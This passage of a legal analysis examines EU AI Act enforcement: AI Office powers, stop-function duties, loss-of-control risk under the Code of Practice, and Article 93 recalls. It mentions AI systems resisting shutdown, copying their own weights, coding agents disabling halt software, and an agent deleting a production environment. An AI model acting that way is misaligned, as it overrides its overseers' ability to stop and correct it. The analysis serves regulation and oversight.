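At €1.37 million a day, the payments would reach €41 million after 30 days and equal the maximum ordinary fine after 219 days. A company that earns more than €1.37 million a day from an assistant could keep it running at a profit. Doing so would be unwise because the company could also be fined, and the AI Office must publish its non-compliance decisions with the company's name and any penalty. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase either kind of penalty.

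### The dispute over centralising these powers

The Commission wanted this role partly because it already supervised general-purpose models and enforced the DSA against the large platforms. If national authorities supervised the systems, a developer might have to explain the same chatbot to authorities in many countries, each of which would need information about the model from the AI Office. The Commission also told member states that doing the work nationally would take 117 full-time staff in total, more than twice the 53 it would need itself. The slow appointment of national authorities has since strengthened its case.

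The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversee data protection in the Union, raised the main objection in a joint opinion of January 2026. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed “Digital Omnibus on AI” Regulation* (2026), they warned that national authorities might be unable to step in if the AI Office did not act. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked for the articles themselves to set clear limits on the AI Office's role. They also wanted the EDPS to remain responsible for AI used by EU institutions, according to eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. A recital of the final law confirms that it does.

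Member states also asked whether the AI Office would be independent enough. The Commission answered that the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority but isn't one, so the same independence requirements don't apply. This may be legally correct, but the concern remains because the Commission also negotiates the Union's trade agreements, and other governments could use those talks to press it to treat one of their companies leniently.

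The Commission had proposed to define most of its powers later, in an implementing act of its own. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, wanted them set out in more detail. Its *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February, put the rules on inspections, commitments and penalties into the law itself. It also changed the first compromise's rule that the AI Office "shall" open proceedings when it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, so that the office "may" start an investigation. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described this as replacing an automatic obligation with a discretionary power. The final law kept "may".

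There is a good practical argument for discretion. Chatbots with millions of users will generate many complaints, and if a small office had to open a formal investigation into every reasonable suspicion, it would have less time for the dangerous cases. The argument against discretion is that nobody else can take action against the provider under the Act. A case normally ends if the AI Office decides not to act, whereas a case that one national authority declines can be taken up by an authority in another country.

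The legislators partly answered this objection by requiring a reply within four months, which the February draft of Article 75 did not. If the AI Office declines a request, it must at least give its reasons. A member state could try to sue the Commission for failing to act, but the word "may" would make such a case hard to win. It would have been safer to let a national authority impose a temporary ban in its own market while it waits for the AI Office's answer. This would have made enforcement somewhat less uniform across the Union, but faster when people are in danger.

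### The implementing act under Article 75d

The final law left a few procedural details to an implementing act, which appears to be still a draft in early December 2026. The Commission published the draft on 12 October, took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the act before the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), dated 19 November, still treats it as a draft. Another implementing act, described on the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, has been in force since 10 August but covers only general-purpose models.

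The draft sets rules for access to the AI Office's evidence, the protection of business secrets and the time limits for penalties. According to Rijo, companies could see the file only through outside advisers. The AI Office has five years to impose a penalty. Under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. The Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft but wants better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

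The AI Office can investigate a system or order a recall without waiting for this act. The law requires it to publish its decisions under Articles 75b and 75c, but it appears to have published none by early December. It may have opened an investigation without announcing it. The Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

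## Whether the stop-button requirement reaches general-purpose models

Article 14 of the Act doesn't require a company that sells only access to a model to provide a stop function, however capable the model is. In the European Commission's consolidated text, every paragraph of the article is about high-risk AI systems. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) starts from the point that only an AI system can be high-risk. According to recital 97, a model isn't a system on its own, but becomes part of one when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The AI Office therefore can't fault the model providers that received its August information requests for selling a model without a stop button.

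Companies often sell this access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market, so having an API doesn't turn a model into a system. The classification is less clear when the company's servers also search the web, run code and store earlier requests for the customer. A court might well treat such a service as a system, because it does much of what a finished product does.

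The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with little human approval. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually counts as an AI system because it has some form of interface. The Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient but calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

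Article 14 applies only to agents with a high-risk use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents with the same basic design, a language model that can call outside tools. The one that screens CVs is high-risk, while the one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties.

The stop-button requirement could still affect a general-purpose model indirectly, through a general-purpose system, through a customer who puts such a system to a new use, or through a high-risk system that contains the model.

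### General-purpose systems offered for high-risk work

A general-purpose AI system is built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. One example is an office assistant that writes letters, analyses spreadsheets and answers questions. Whether such a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that it was unsettled whether a provider could avoid the high-risk rules simply by describing its agent differently.

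Under the Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose would include those uses and the system would be high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's other material contradicted it. For example, if the terms of an office assistant forbid hiring decisions but its website shows a personnel manager using it to rank applicants, the assistant would be high-risk and would need a stop function once Article 14 applies.

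The familiar button that interrupts an answer might be enough for an assistant that only answers questions. An assistant that keeps working after the user closes the window would also need a way to stop its background tasks.

The guidelines aren't binding, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* still lists them as a draft. A provider could also avoid the result by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials, and many probably will.

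Article 75(2) uses a broader test, covering general-purpose systems that deployers *can* use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, whatever the provider intended. If national authorities have sufficient reason to consider such a system non-compliant, they must evaluate it together with the AI Office. The paragraph only determines who carries out the evaluation. Whether a system is high-risk still depends on Article 6, so an assistant is not high-risk merely because it can sort CVs. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so Article 75(2) matters mainly for assistants built on another company's model.

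### Customers who become providers

Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who modifies the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. For example, an employer might buy an assistant whose provider has excluded use in hiring, then set it up to score every job application. The employer would then have to provide a stop function, a risk management system and technical documentation, even though it has never seen the software's code.

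The law is less clear if a recruiter occasionally pastes a CV into the assistant and asks for an opinion. The employer has arguably misused the system without modifying its purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle how much a customer has to do before it becomes a provider.

The Omnibus rewrote Article 25(2) to give these new providers more help. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. These duties do not apply if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one. Such an exclusion can therefore free the original provider from the high-risk requirements as well as the duty to help.

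This is defensible because the employer ignored a clear warning, but it makes the company that knows least about the software responsible for building a stop function. In practice, the employer can build one only around what it controls, such as user accounts, the applicant database and the connection to its email.

### Models inside somebody else's high-risk system

A company that builds its own hiring tool on a bare model is the tool's provider from the start, so Article 25(1) is not needed to make it one. The model's developer is a supplier, and Article 25(4) requires the two to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act.

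This agreement could affect the stop function because the tool's provider may need to know whether it can cancel a request that the model is already processing, or how to tell which of its customers' requests are still running. But the tool's provider is still responsible for building the stop function. The model's developer only has to help, and a small provider may have little influence over how much help the agreement requires.

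The Omnibus postponed Article 25 along with the other high-risk rules.

### What Article 55 requires instead

Article 55 has applied to models with systemic risk since August 2025. A model has that status if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, and it can consider the model's autonomy and use of tools when doing so.

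According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The article mentions neither a stop button nor a safe state. It applies only to models with systemic risk, so a company can sell a smaller model for use in agents with no duty to include a stop button or mitigate systemic risks.

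Most of Article 55's practical content comes from the Code of Practice. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), covers models, not systems. Providers must still consider, as far as they can foresee, the software that customers may build the model into.

### Loss of control in the Code

The chapter requires every signatory to examine four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals.

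For each named risk, the provider must work out how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It must also define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For loss of control, a provider might define a tier as the model being able to copy itself to an outside server without help. The provider then compares the test results with its tiers and adds a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and safeguards can fail.

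Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. So a company could have to withdraw a model before anyone has been harmed and without an order from the Commission.

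The weakness of this rule is that the company defines what is acceptable. It must justify its criteria and report its reasoning to the AI Office, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office can use those conditions to check whether a company is keeping a model on sale after its reasoning for doing so no longer holds.

None of this explicitly requires a company to build a stop function. The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering a model's output, limiting access to vetted users and giving agents identifiers, but not shutdown. Still, a company could hardly show that its loss-of-control risk is acceptable if it had no reliable way to shut down the copies of its model on its own servers, so the Code probably requires that ability indirectly. It doesn't set a time limit for the shutdown or require that the shutdown leave customers'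 systems in a safe state.

The rule on proceeding also covers a company's own use of its models. This could matter for models the company never sells. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that such models are outside the Act. This is disputable, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

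### When signatories must report an incident

The Code sets these deadlines for an initial report to the AI Office, save in exceptional circumstances:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the unauthorised copying of the model's weights | 5 days |
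| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

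The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 73. It covers a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model.

A model that ignored a shutdown command during a test but caused no harm wouldn't trigger any of these deadlines. The Code would treat this as a near miss. It could require the company to revise its risk assessment and send the AI Office an updated report, but only "within a reasonable amount of time". That is surprisingly relaxed, given that the Code defines this risk partly by the ability to shut a model down.

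### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta has refused to sign any of the Code, and TechInformed noted that no Chinese companies had signed.

Article 55 applies equally to companies that haven't signed the Code. They must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. For instance, a non-signatory could use its own method for assessing loss of control, but it would have to explain why the method is good enough. It doesn't have to follow the Code's rule on withdrawing a model, but it would need another convincing way to deal with an unacceptable risk.

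The AI Office could still find that a company that signed the Code had done too little about loss of control. CSET writes that regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, but the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55(2) also reserves the formal presumption of conformity for harmonised standards.

### An example: a recruitment agent built through an API

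Suppose that in 2028 a firm with twelve employees sells an AI recruitment agent used by several hundred employers. The agent reads applications, ranks candidates, books interviews and sends rejection emails. It runs on the firm's servers and gets its reasoning from a large developer's model through an API.

The agent is high-risk under Annex III, point 4(a), which covers recruitment. The small firm is its provider and must supply the stop function, and the employers are deployers. The model's developer must meet Article 55 if its model carries systemic risk, but doesn't have to provide the employers with a stop button. Light retraining wouldn't change these duties. The firm would become a model provider only if its retraining used more than a third of the original training's computing power, under the Commission's non-binding guidelines as Nannini and colleagues explain them.

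The agent rejects 240 applicants for a warehouse job and starts emailing them, one every ten seconds. Ten minutes later, after 60 emails have gone out, a recruiter notices that it has rejected everyone with a foreign diploma and presses stop. Whether the other 180 emails go out depends on what the firm built the stop button to halt. If the agent has already queued them all on the employer's mail server for timed delivery, halting the agent won't stop any of them.

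| Who acts | What they do | What halts | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Presses the stop function | The agent's work for this employer | Emails waiting on the mail server; the agent at other employers |
| Employer's IT staff | Revoke the agent's access to email, calendar and applicant data | Its new actions in the employer's systems | The agent itself, on the firm's servers, with any data it has already copied |
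| Small firm | Shuts down the service | The agent at all employers | Tasks already passed to other companies' software |
| Model's developer | Suspends the firm's API account | The agent's access to this model | The firm's software, which may switch to another model |
| Model's developer | Withdraws the model from its API | Every product that depends on that API | Products that switch to another model; copies of the model elsewhere |

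A good stop function would cancel the 180 waiting emails, prevent new actions and give the recruiter a list of the 60 applicants who need a correction. The developer can't do this because it doesn't know which emails the agent has sent, but the small firm can if it records each action and keeps the emails in its own queue until they are due.

As with any stop function, the control should be outside the model. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing limits in the software that connects the model to its tools. For example, the firm could allow the agent to draft rejections but require a recruiter to approve each batch before it goes out. Software that tracks dependencies between steps could hold back the emails while letting the agent continue booking interviews for a different job.

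The developer's stop is also easy to undo by accident. API services sometimes fail, so a careful firm might have its agent switch automatically to a second model. But if the developer suspends the account because the agent is behaving dangerously, the same backup keeps it running. The firm should ensure its software doesn't treat a deliberate suspension as an outage.

### Is it enough to regulate the system?

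The best argument for leaving models out of Article 14 is that the system's provider knows what a halt would do. In the recruitment example, the small firm knows about the waiting emails, but the model's developer doesn't. A model also can't act in the outside world until somebody connects it to tools, so a stop in the connecting software can prevent the harmful action without disturbing the developer's other customers. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, likewise want oversight to shift towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and their tools.

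The Act's rules for AI systems can also be strict. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour changes over time in ways the provider can't trace. On that view, the provider must solve the problem or keep the agent off the market, even without a model-level duty.

However, these requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents that can do serious damage aren't high-risk. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) cites a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. Coding agents normally fall outside Annex III, and the Act doesn't require a stop function for such agents, either in the system or in the model.

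### The case for a stop duty on models and agents

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each site where somebody can halt it. The duty would cover the model and the other sites, because control over an agent is divided and a stop at one point may leave activity running elsewhere. Perez would also let authorities order an interruption at the infrastructure level in an emergency.

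A model's developer has two advantages that support applying the requirement to it. It can see requests from all its customers, so it may notice that hundreds of agents have begun to misbehave in the same way when each customer sees only one odd case. It can also act when a small firm's staff are asleep, or when the firm is bankrupt or unwilling to respond. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt make a related efficiency argument that, for some risks, one safeguard in the model is more reliable than asking every agent developer to build its own.

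Perez also offers some evidence on what is missing when nobody stops a harmful system. Two language models classified reports of AI incidents, and Perez decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm. Of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the study, 972 had no stop. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but absent, and the missing element was usually legal authority. But for agentic systems, it was technical in 30 of 35 cases.

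This supports a duty to build stops into agents, since an order is little use if nobody can carry it out. It gives much less support for a similar duty on models. Of the 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. Perez also warns that the classification of autonomy was among the least reliable parts of the study. Systems that resisted being stopped appeared only twice in the whole collection, but half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, before agents were widely used.

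### Would such a duty be workable, and who would control it?

Gardhouse and Oueslati doubt that even the existing requirement suits agents. An agent may act faster than people can intervene, and may place orders or make payments that nobody can reverse, so there may be no clear safe state to return to. Stopping a whole model is harder still. A developer that cuts off a model can't know whether it is interrupting a student's essay or a hospital's work on patient records, and it can't halt copies that others have downloaded and run.

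These are good reasons not to copy Article 14 word for word into the rules for models, but they are weaker against a narrower duty. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. The shutdown requirement covered only models under the developer's control, which avoided the problem of downloaded copies, and developers would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. An EU version could start with a smaller requirement, such as the ability to suspend one customer's account within a fixed time without affecting other customers.

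The objection about power is harder to answer with technical limits. If thousands of businesses depend on one model, the company that controls its off switch can harm all of them, and a government can pressure that company. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore them until 1 July. Customers in Europe lost access because of an order from a government they have no influence over.

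But Anthropic could do this without any law requiring a stop function, because companies that run models on their own servers already have an off switch. A legal duty would therefore add little to their power. There are no rules on who may order the switch's use, on what evidence, and when service must resume. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent statutory process. The fear of concentrated power is thus mainly an argument for limiting how companies and governments use the switch.

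The EU could take a first step for models with systemic risk without amending the Act. Article 55 already requires providers to mitigate loss of control, and Gardhouse and Oueslati have asked the AI Office to explain what that means for agents. The AI Office could issue guidance asking providers to show that they can suspend a single account, how long this takes and how they warn the customer. This guidance wouldn't cover an agent like Kiro if it ran on a model without systemic risk. To cover such agents, legislators would have to extend the stop-function requirement beyond the high-risk list, at least to agents that can take irreversible actions.

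## Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a general-purpose model under Article 93

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. An order against an AI system leaves the underlying model on the market, so if the AI Office bans a developer's chatbot, other companies can still build products on the same model. The surrounding articles govern how the Commission collects evidence and what it can do if the provider refuses.

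Only the Commission may enforce the duties of model providers, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88* page. National authorities therefore can't use the Article 93 power themselves, but they may ask the Commission to act if their own tasks require it. The AI Office must answer within four months when the request concerns an AI system built on a model from the same provider. Article 88 sets no time limit for answering a request about a model.

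### How a case begins

The AI Office can investigate a model provider on its own initiative, as the European Commission's *Recital 162* page confirms. It can also act on complaints from downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model. They may complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Article 53 requires model providers to keep technical documentation, inform downstream providers and have a copyright policy. Article 54 requires providers outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative, and Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

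Downstream providers are well placed to notice a model's faults because they see how it behaves in real products. But they depend on the developer to supply the model, so some will prefer not to report the faults they find.

A warning can also come from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office on the risks of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Commission's *Article 90* page shows that an alert must describe the facts and give reasons. At least a simple majority of the panel must support it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 experts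 if all 60 seats are filled. This rule protects companies from an alert backed by only one researcher, but a majority could be hard to get quickly in an emergency.

After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers but doesn't have to. It must first inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can also use its powers without an alert.

### Requests for information

Suppose a large developer offers a model that carries systemic risk, and customers report that coding agents built on it sometimes disable the software meant to halt them. The AI Office would probably first ask the developer what it knows.

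Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the time allowed and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. Here the AI Office could ask for the developer's own shutdown tests and all the customer reports. The provider must answer and may do so through its lawyers, but it remains responsible for what they send.

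Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum time for a provider to answer the Commission's request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for these cases and lets a provider ask for an extension before the deadline. The Commission must consider whether the extra time would harm the investigation.

### Testing the model

If the documents are not enough to establish whether the provider has complied, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* page shows that the Office may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without first finding the documents insufficient. For the coding agents, the Office could therefore send its questions and begin testing in the same week.

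Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can require access for evaluators to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, but must specify the access it wants in a decision. Evaluators may ask to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it, and to have every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

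Access to the infrastructure matters more than access to source code when evaluating whether a model can be stopped. An evaluator using an ordinary API can tell a coding agent to halt and see that it stops replying, but only someone with access to the servers can check whether its processes are still running.

Articles 90 to 94 don't give officials the right to enter a model provider's premises, although officials may do so when they investigate an AI system developed by the same provider as its underlying model. If a provider refuses access to its model, the Commission's remedy is a fine.

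The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It may choose them through an open call or from a standing list, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It must consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with providers during at least the previous 12 months, when judging their independence. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and many of those will have worked with the companies that make them.

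### Dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, access or measures, but it doesn't have to. In practice, most concerns will first be raised in less formal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* page calls technical compliance dialogues, which the AI Office has held with providers since 2025, its "first tool of choice". The Commission reserves its formal powers, including withdrawal and recall, for cases that these dialogues don't resolve.

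During a structured dialogue on measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The developer of the coding model might promise to move its halt control out of the agents' reach and to block unattended use until then. The Commission can make such commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which a company can end a case by changing its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the rules.

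The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the provider doesn't keep its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a provider simply for breaking a commitment. Article 101, which governs fines for model providers, allows fines for breaching the Act's relevant provisions and for failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, but doesn't list broken commitments. Article 75c does list them for same-provider systems. The Commission could avoid this uncertainty by formally requesting the promised measure under Article 93 and fining the provider if it still didn't carry it out.

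### What the Commission can request

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures "where necessary and appropriate", and then lists them under three points. In the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider may have to:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- (b) add safeguards, where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the Union
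- (c) restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

Point (a) leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties, probably because the legislators meant point (b) to deal with systemic risk. But a provider that has stopped tracking serious incidents is in breach of Article 55 even if an evaluation of its model reveals nothing alarming. In that case, the Commission can fine the provider, but neither (a) nor (b) clearly allows it to request that the provider start tracking incidents again.

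Point (b) requires an evaluation and a serious concern, but no breach. A provider that has complied fully with the Act may still have to add safeguards if the evaluation raises such a concern.

### Does point (c) stand alone?

Point (c) contains no condition of its own, so read literally, it lets the Commission request a recall whenever it considers one necessary and appropriate. The legislators did attach a condition to point (b), which supports this reading. EU law would still require the Commission to act proportionately, so it couldn't request a recall over a missing page of documentation.

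One objection is that this makes the harshest measure the easiest to justify. The Commission would need an evaluation before requesting an extra safety filter, but not before requesting that the model be withdrawn from the market. A provider would therefore argue that (c) is a stronger remedy for the situations in (a) and (b), not a separate power. Christoph's account is close to this view, since it describes Article 93 as available when the AI Office finds non-compliance or serious systemic risk, with withdrawal as the most extreme case.

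The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 164* supports a slightly different reading, because it lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the means of enforcing "compliance with the obligations". On that reading, Article 93(1)(c) would require a breach, but a breach of Article 55 would be enough, and no evaluation would be necessary.

| Situation | (c) stands alone | (c) needs the grounds in (a) or (b) | (c) needs a breach |
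|---|---|---|---|
| Provider breaches Article 53 and won't correct it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provider breaches Article 55; no evaluation yet | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation raises serious concern; no breach | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong signs of danger; no evaluation and no breach | Yes | No | No |

("Yes" means that the Commission may request a withdrawal or recall if it is also proportionate.)

The best reading is probably close to the one in the first column. A measure has to be necessary for some purpose, and the only purposes of this part of the Act are to enforce the duties of model providers and to deal with systemic risks. The Commission should therefore need solid evidence of a breach or of a systemic risk, but not a completed evaluation. A recital can help explain an article but can't add a condition to it. Still, the objection about filters and recalls is a good one, and a court might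 well accept it.

Little scholarship covers Article 93. In April, the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduced the first scholarly commentary devoted to the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. The commentary began with Chapter V of the Act, while Article 93 is in Chapter IX. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, warned that many of the most important provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation.

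The choice between the readings matters most for older models. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If (c) requires a breach, the Commission can hardly recall one of these models before then, because its provider has no duties to breach. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, advises providers to work out which of their models the duties already cover. For newer models, a cautious Commission would avoid the problem by collecting evidence of a breach and completing an evaluation before requesting a recall, but it wouldn't have time to do this in an emergency.

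### Is a "request" binding?

A request under Article 93 is in effect an order, because the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out the requested measure. This is so even though "request" sounds voluntary and Article 93 doesn't say that providers "shall" comply, as Articles 91 and 92 do for information and access.

An order under Article 93 is weaker than most because the Commission can't carry it out itself. The Commission can access the developer's servers only for evaluations, and these articles don't let it have a website blocked. If the developer keeps its model on sale, the Commission can only fine the developer and make another request.

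The provider should also be able to challenge the request in court immediately, because it could be fined for ignoring it. EU law lets a company challenge a Commission act that has binding legal effects on it, and the Commission could hardly call a request voluntary while threatening a fine for ignoring it. The request would stay in force during the case unless the provider asked the court to suspend it and showed that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. A provider losing customers to a rival might be able to show this, though judges are usually reluctant to treat lost income as irreparable.

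### What it means to recall a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. The definition of recall would not fit models even if "model" replaced "system", because it covers products that deployers already have, whereas most of a model's direct customers are downstream providers, who use it as a component.

A sensible adaptation would treat withdrawal as ending the supply of the model to new customers, and recall as ending its use by existing ones. The developer of the coding model would close its API to new accounts for a withdrawal and to all accounts for a recall. The distinction is less clear than it is for physical products because each API request is arguably a new supply, in which case a withdrawal alone would cut off existing customers too.

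A withdrawal should also cover the developer's own products. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and sells that system, so a developer that closed its API but kept the model running in its own chatbot would not have withdrawn it.

The power to restrict may prove the most useful of the three, because the Commission can use it to address only the dangerous use. It could request that the developer stop supplying the coding model for agents that run unattended, while programmers continue to use it for suggestions they check themselves. Whichever power it uses, the Commission should specify the accounts and functions affected and the deadline for each step, because a provider could otherwise argue for months about what a word like "recall" means.

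### The provider's right to be heard

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page shows that model providers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, with the necessary changes. The Commission must therefore normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment before requesting a measure, as a national authority must before ordering a recall. In urgent cases, the Commission can hear the provider afterwards.

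A fine requires a second, more elaborate procedure. The Commission must send the provider preliminary findings, and the implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider receives the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file unredacted, and they may not pass on its contents.

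The two minimum periods total five weeks, so the procedural rules would not make these cases slow. If the Commission gave the provider a couple of weeks to withdraw the model and wrote its decisions quickly, it could in theory move from a draft request to a fine within about two months.

### Acting before the investigation is finished

The Commission's implementing regulation, in force since August 2026, allows it to impose interim measures on a model provider, a power the AI Act does not expressly give it. Under Article 5(3) of the regulation, the Commission can order these measures by decision when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks convincing at first sight.

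The legal basis for this power is doubtful. Articles 92 and 101 authorised the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Taking a product off the market looks like more than a detailed arrangement, and an implementing act cannot add essential elements to the law it implements. The draft implementing act was meant only to supply procedures for the enforcement powers, and PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* described it as their "procedural engine".

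The Commission's best defence would be that Article 93(1)(c) already gives it the power to have a model withdrawn, and that the implementing regulation only sets out how to use that power urgently. This defence fails if (c) requires an evaluation, because an interim ban without one would then have no legal basis.

Article 5(3) has other weaknesses. It refers to measures "before opening proceedings", so a provider could argue that the power ends once the Commission formally opens a case. It requires an apparent infringement, so it doesn't cover a dangerous model whose provider has complied with all its duties. Article 101 doesn't expressly provide a fine for disobeying an interim measure. In an emergency, the safest course would be to make an ordinary request under Article 93(1)(c) on the same day, postpone the hearing and keep the interim decision as a fallback.

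A competition case gives some idea of how quickly the Commission can order interim measures. In December 2025 it opened a formal investigation into Meta for shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* says the Commission sent its objections in February 2026, supplemented them in April and ordered interim measures on 9 June. Steptoe called this rapid, and it was by the standards of competition law, where the Commission has used such measures sparingly, according to Houthoff's *A rare show of force*.

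The AI Office may be able to act faster than this comparison suggests. In competition cases the Commission must show a risk of serious *and irreparable* harm, while Article 5(3) requires only serious damage. Officials would also have a stronger reason to hurry if an AI model were causing accidents than in a dispute over access to a messaging app. Still, six months is a long time, and the part of the Commission that needed it is much better staffed than the AI Office.

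### The fine for a small provider and for Alphabet

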